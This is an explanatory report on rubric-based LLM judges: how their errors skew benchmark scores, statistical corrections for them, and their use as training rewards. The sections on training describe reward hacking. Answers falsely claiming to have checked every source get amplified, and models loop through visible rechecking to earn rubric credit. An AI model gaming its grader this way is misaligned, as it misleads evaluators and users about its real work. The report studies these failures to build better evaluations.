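In another 38 cases, all three models gave one answer and all three analysts gave the other. That is about one in 75 of the cases in which each group was unanimous. Reviewers who check only disputed or low-confidence verdicts will never see such errors, so a developer should also have reviewers check a random sample of verdicts on which the judges agree.

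## What judge errors do to benchmark scores and training

A benchmark score is usually the share of criteria the judge marks as met. Even when most verdicts are right, that share can be far from the share actually met. When the verdicts are used to train a model, the same errors can change how it behaves.

### From verdicts to a pass rate

Suppose a model's work truly meets a share *p* of the criteria. The judge is right about a share *s* of the met criteria and a share *t* of the unmet ones. It passes the met criteria it judges correctly and the unmet ones it gets wrong, so its pass rate is:

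q = s × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p)

If s = t = 0.89, roughly the accuracy of the best judge on coding records, a model that meets 50% of the criteria scores 0.445 + 0.055, or 50%, because the wrongful passes and wrongful fails cancel out. A model that meets 70% scores 0.623 + 0.033, or 65.6%, because the judge has more met criteria to fail by mistake and fewer unmet ones to pass by mistake. The 20-point gap between the two models therefore shrinks to 15.6 points in their scores.

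Rearranging the formula shows how much of a gap survives:

q = (1 − t) + (s + t − 1) × p

The multiplier s + t − 1 equals 2 × the judge's balanced accuracy − 1. A judge with a balanced accuracy of 89% preserves 78% of the true difference between two models, one with 77% preserves 54%, and a guessing judge preserves none.

Balanced accuracy doesn't determine the score itself, though. The three judges below all have a balanced accuracy of 89%, but they differ in leniency.

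| True share met | Even judge (s = 0.89, t = 0.89) | Strict judge (s = 0.80, t = 0.98) | Lenient judge (s = 0.98, t = 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34.4% | 25.4% | 43.4% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 41.0% | 59.0% |
| 70% | 65.6% | 56.6% | 74.6% |
| 90% | 81.2% | 72.2% | 90.2% |

The strict and lenient judges score the same work 18 points apart, but they put the models in the same order with the same gaps between them. A leaderboard that uses a single judge can therefore rank models correctly even if every score is wrong. Comparing scores from different judges is much riskier, because the choice of judge alone can produce an 18-point difference.

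The three judges that Pan and colleagues compared differed even more, passing between 55% and 80% of the same replies. Separate calls and written reasoning narrowed the range to 62% to 74%, but a developer who changed judges between tests could still see an unchanged model's score rise by 12 points.

### Scoring only complete success

Small judge error rates are much more damaging when a benchmark counts a task as passed only if the work meets every criterion. If a judge is right 95% of the time on each of 20 criteria and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 verdicts right with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

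Suppose a judge is right about each criterion 95% of the time and its errors are independent. It will pass only 36% of the work that meets all 20 criteria. It will also pass 1.9% of the work that misses exactly one, because it will sometimes be wrong about that criterion and right about the other 19. If a model meets every criterion on half of its tasks and misses one on each of the others, its true rate of complete success is 50%, but the measured rate would be 19%. The average share of criteria the model meets would be distorted much less, measuring about 93% instead of 97.5%.

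The longer a rubric is, the more likely a judge is to get at least one verdict wrong. The medical and writing rubrics in RubricHub average more than 30 criteria. If errors are independent, a judge that is 95% accurate on each of 30 criteria gets every verdict right only 21% of the time, and one that is 99% accurate does so 74% of the time. Real errors are probably less damaging, because they tend to cluster in the same difficult pieces of work and leave more of the rest free of mistakes. Developers can also have a program check some criteria instead of the model, as Li and colleagues did in RubricHub for requirements such as format and word count.

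### Correcting a score with human labels

If *s* and *t* are known, the pass-rate formula can be solved for the true rate:

p = (q + t − 1) ÷ (s + t − 1)

For the model that scored 65.6%, this gives 0.546 ÷ 0.78, or 70%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges, estimating *s* and *t* from a human-labelled sample. It also adds a confidence interval and a way of choosing the labelled sample to shorten that interval.

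*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is unreliable for a weak judge, because it then divides by a number close to zero. An error of one point in the measured pass rate becomes 1.3 points after correction when s = t = 0.89, and 10 points when s = t = 0.55.

The correction can also mislead with a good judge if *s* or *t* differs between the models being compared. Suppose a developer measures *s* = *t* = 0.89 on model A's work and uses the same values for model B. Model B's failures are harder to spot, so the judge's real *t* on its work is only 0.79. Both models actually meet 60% of the criteria, but A scores 57.8% and B scores 61.8%. The correction returns A to 60% but raises B to 65.1%, increasing B's false lead from 4 points to about 5.

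Such differences are likely in practice. A judge that favors its own work has a lower *t* on that work than on other models' work. Stronger models may also make subtler mistakes than weaker ones, so a judge's *t* could fall as the models it grades improve.

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids the problem by using human labels on the same model's work. One version, called PPI++, combines them with the judge's verdicts like this:

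estimate = people's pass rate on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the unlabelled work − judge's pass rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose people mark 62% of 200 criteria as met, and the judge passes 66% of the same 200 and 70% of 5,000 others. With λ = 1, the estimate is 62 + (70 − 66), or 66%. The judge's leniency raises both of its pass rates, so the subtraction cancels it. The remaining 4 points are the judge's estimate of how much better the unlabelled work is than the sample.

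The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's verdicts correlate only weakly with people's, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. A good judge makes the estimate much more precise. When half of the criteria are met and s = t = 0.89, 200 human labels plus a very large number of verdicts are about as precise as 510 human labels without a judge. With s = t = 0.6, the same combination is only about as precise as 208 human labels.

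This method needs a new labelled sample for every model, while the Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse one sample if the judge is equally accurate on every model. Labels in Peng and colleagues' dataset cost roughly $10 each, so 200 labels at that price would add about $2,000 per model. Both methods treat the human labels as correct, so neither removes errors in them.

### Rubric verdicts as a training reward

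In training, the judge's scores determine which answers a model becomes more likely to write. Gunjal and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write 16 answers to each question and GPT-4o-mini score them against that question's rubric. In one version, the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. In another, the judge read the whole rubric, weighed the criteria itself, and gave a single rating from 1 to 10.

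The training method, called GRPO, compares each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Some errors that distort a benchmark score are harmless in training. If a strict judge takes 0.2 off every answer's reward, the average falls by the same amount, so the advantages don't change. A mistake about one answer does change them. Suppose four answers deserve rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, but the judge wrongly fails the best one on a criterion worth 0.3. Its reward drops to 0.6, just below the new average of 0.625, so training makes the best answer less likely.

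The single-rating version gave the best results overall. Compared with training on a judge's ratings without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of that gain may come from learning what this judge rates highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because its questions have fixed answers.

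Gunjal and colleagues also repeated the training on medical questions with judges of different sizes. The table shows the trained models' scores.

| Judge used in training | With a rubric | Without a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |

When the judges had no rubric, training with the smallest one (7B) produced clearly the worst model. When they had rubrics, it produced a slightly better model than training with either of the two larger Qwen judges. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubrics help judges of every size, but the gains of 0.1 and 0.8 points for the 14B and 32B judges are too small to support that. The 4.7-point gain for the 7B judge is better evidence that a rubric can make up for a judge's small size.

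### How training exploits a judge's errors

Training also makes a judge's errors more common. Suppose 2% of a model's answers claim to have checked every source, and this claim leads the judge to pass a criterion the answers don't meet. On a benchmark, the error affects 2% of answers and hardly matters. But if the model writes 16 answers to each question during training, about 28% of questions will have at least one answer with the claim. Those answers tend to earn above-average rewards, so the claim becomes more frequent with each round of training, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

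A judge's accuracy before training can also overstate its accuracy later, because training shifts the model's answers towards the ones the judge gets wrong. Developers have to keep collecting human labels on new answers to detect this.

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems with the Rubrics as Rewards method and tested them on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. In 48.1% of attempts, the trained model got stuck in a loop of rewriting and rechecking its steps, often without finishing. The rubrics gave credit for visible checking, so more checking raised the reward without improving the answer.

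The judge may have made no mistake in these cases, because the solutions did recheck their work. A more accurate judge wouldn't have helped, because the rubric gave credit for the wrong thing.

To discourage looping, Xie and colleagues have the judge link each criterion to one step of the solution. The rubric reward then applies only to that step, and the reward for a correct final answer is calculated separately. Looping fell to 26.5% of attempts, and average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose by 3.57 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 2.75 for a 32-billion one. A step that satisfies the rubric still earns extra reward, and looping remained common, so Xie and colleagues go too far in saying that the design removes the incentive to loop.

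The change also addresses a problem that exists even when every verdict is right. A single reward for a whole solution treats its good and bad steps alike. In a sample of 1,000 solutions, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with a correct answer were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with a wrong answer were correct. Rewarding only the final answer has the same weakness, so the problem isn't specific to rubrics.

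A judge that does very well on tests can still give poor results in training. In the EvoLM experiments, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the reward model that had far outscored their rubric judges. The resulting model averaged 59.7% on 12 benchmarks, the lowest of the trained models in their main comparison, while the model trained with their own method averaged 69.3%. On HumanEval+, a coding test, the two models scored 47.9% and 86.2% respectively, although they were level on school maths.

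Li and colleagues attribute this to *over-optimisation*, in which training pushes answers away from the kind the reward model can judge reliably and towards ones it scores highly. This explanation fits the result, but the final benchmark scores don't show it directly. Stronger evidence would be a reward that kept rising while people's ratings of the answers fell.

Rubric-graded tests may also overstate the ability of models trained with rubrics. In RubricHub, a version of Qwen3-14B trained on science rubrics scored 86.2 on the rubric-graded benchmark ResearchQA, compared with 77.6 for GPT-5, but only 58.5 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 85.7 for GPT-5. Someone who saw only the ResearchQA scores would badly misjudge which model knows more science. These results don't prove that the trained model exploited its judge, because the tests measure different skills and the training data drew on ResearchQA's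 questions.

One way to reduce the risk is to look for loopholes before training starts. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) have a model write deliberately bad answers whose faults the current rubric might miss. A reviewing model that hasn't seen the rubric lists the faults, and these become new criteria. The method also drops any criterion that a weak model's answers pass clearly more often than a strong model's. Training Qwen3.5-9B with the resulting rubrics gave a HealthBench score 4.5% higher than training with rubrics from the best rival method. That comparison covers the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from closing loopholes.

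### Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

Two 2026 studies seem to disagree. In RubricHub, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on medical questions, using the same kind of rubrics with four different judges. They tested the trained models on two medical benchmarks, HealthBench and LLMEval-Med.

| Judge used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.3 | 71.8 |
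| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 62.3 | 71.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.2 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.4 | 77.7 |

The two larger judges produced better models on both tests. The smaller judges still helped a great deal. The model had scored only 22.8 on HealthBench before training, and even the 7-billion-parameter judge produced about 86% of the gain that GPT-OSS-120B did. The researchers chose GPT-OSS-120B for their main experiments because Qwen3-235B was several times slower.

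Adding criteria that describe a fault and subtract points lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, which the researchers attribute to judges' low accuracy on such criteria. Gunjal and colleagues saw no such loss in a similar test, where the trained model scored 37.2% with or without criteria about common mistakes. They worded these criteria positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and a reply earned points for meeting them. The wording may explain the difference, though the two studies also used different models and judges. Tkachenko and colleagues use only positive weights and advise leaving out any criterion that a simple judge can't grade reliably.

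EvoLM appears to show the opposite effect of judge size. Larger judges were generally more accurate, but the best model was trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge. The last column of the table below leaves out the two coding tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

| Judge used in training | Trained model, all 12 tests | Trained model, 10 tests without coding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 67.9% | 66.7% |
| 1.7B | 69.3% | 67.7% |
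| 4B | 66.5% | 66.7% |
| 8B | 67.1% | 67.0% |
| 14B | 69.0% | 67.6% |
| 32B | 67.7% | 67.9% |

Li and colleagues suggest that larger judges tolerate vague criteria. If a large judge can tell better answers from worse ones with a vague rubric, the rubric writer has less reason to be precise. The 8-billion-parameter judge was more accurate with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's rubrics, which fits this idea.

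But the lead this explanation tries to account for may not be real. The model trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge was only 0.3 points ahead of the one trained with the 14-billion judge, and the model trained with the 32-billion judge comes first if the coding tests are excluded. Changes unrelated to judge size, such as how often training switched between the writer and the answering model, moved the average by up to about 1.5 points.

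EvoLM's 12-test average seems to depend only weakly on the quality of the reward. The 0.6-billion-parameter judge performed close to chance, yet the model trained with it scored higher than those trained with the 4-, 8- and 32-billion-parameter judges. In another variant, only 23% of the rubrics still had the required format late in training, yet the trained model scored 69.5%, slightly higher than the main version. The safest reading is therefore that judge size made no clear difference to the trained model, rather than that a small judge is best.

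Differences in study design can explain why judge size mattered in RubricHub but not in EvoLM. RubricHub's rubrics were long, came from frontier models and stayed fixed during training, so the judge had to apply whatever criteria they contained. EvoLM's rubrics had about three criteria each and changed during training to suit the judge, often by including the expected answer. RubricHub started from a base model that had almost everything to learn about answering medical questions, and tested it on that skill. EvoLM started from a model that already scored around 95% on school maths, and used mostly general tests with checkable answers. RubricHub's smallest judge was also its oldest, so age may explain part of the difference between its judges.

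Work on code suggests that a good rubric reduces the need for a large judge. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics*, had a strong model explore a software project and write a rubric for fixing a bug in it. A separate judge then used the rubric to choose among 16 proposed fixes. Writing the rubric required a frontier model, but a lightweight judge applied it nearly as well as a frontier one. With proposals from Qwen3-Coder-30B, the chosen fixes solved 54.2% of 500 problems, 4 percentage points more than the best method that didn't explore the project.

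That experiment only selected among finished fixes, and the judge's mistakes would matter more if its scores were used to train a model. Raghavendra and colleagues also looked at fixes that passed the project's tests but got a low rubric score. In 54% of these cases, the rubric found a real problem, such as a fix that hid the symptom and left the cause. In the other 46%, the objections were of little use, and some fixes lost points only for taking a different approach from the one the rubric described. Using low scores like these as a training reward would teach a model to avoid code that works.
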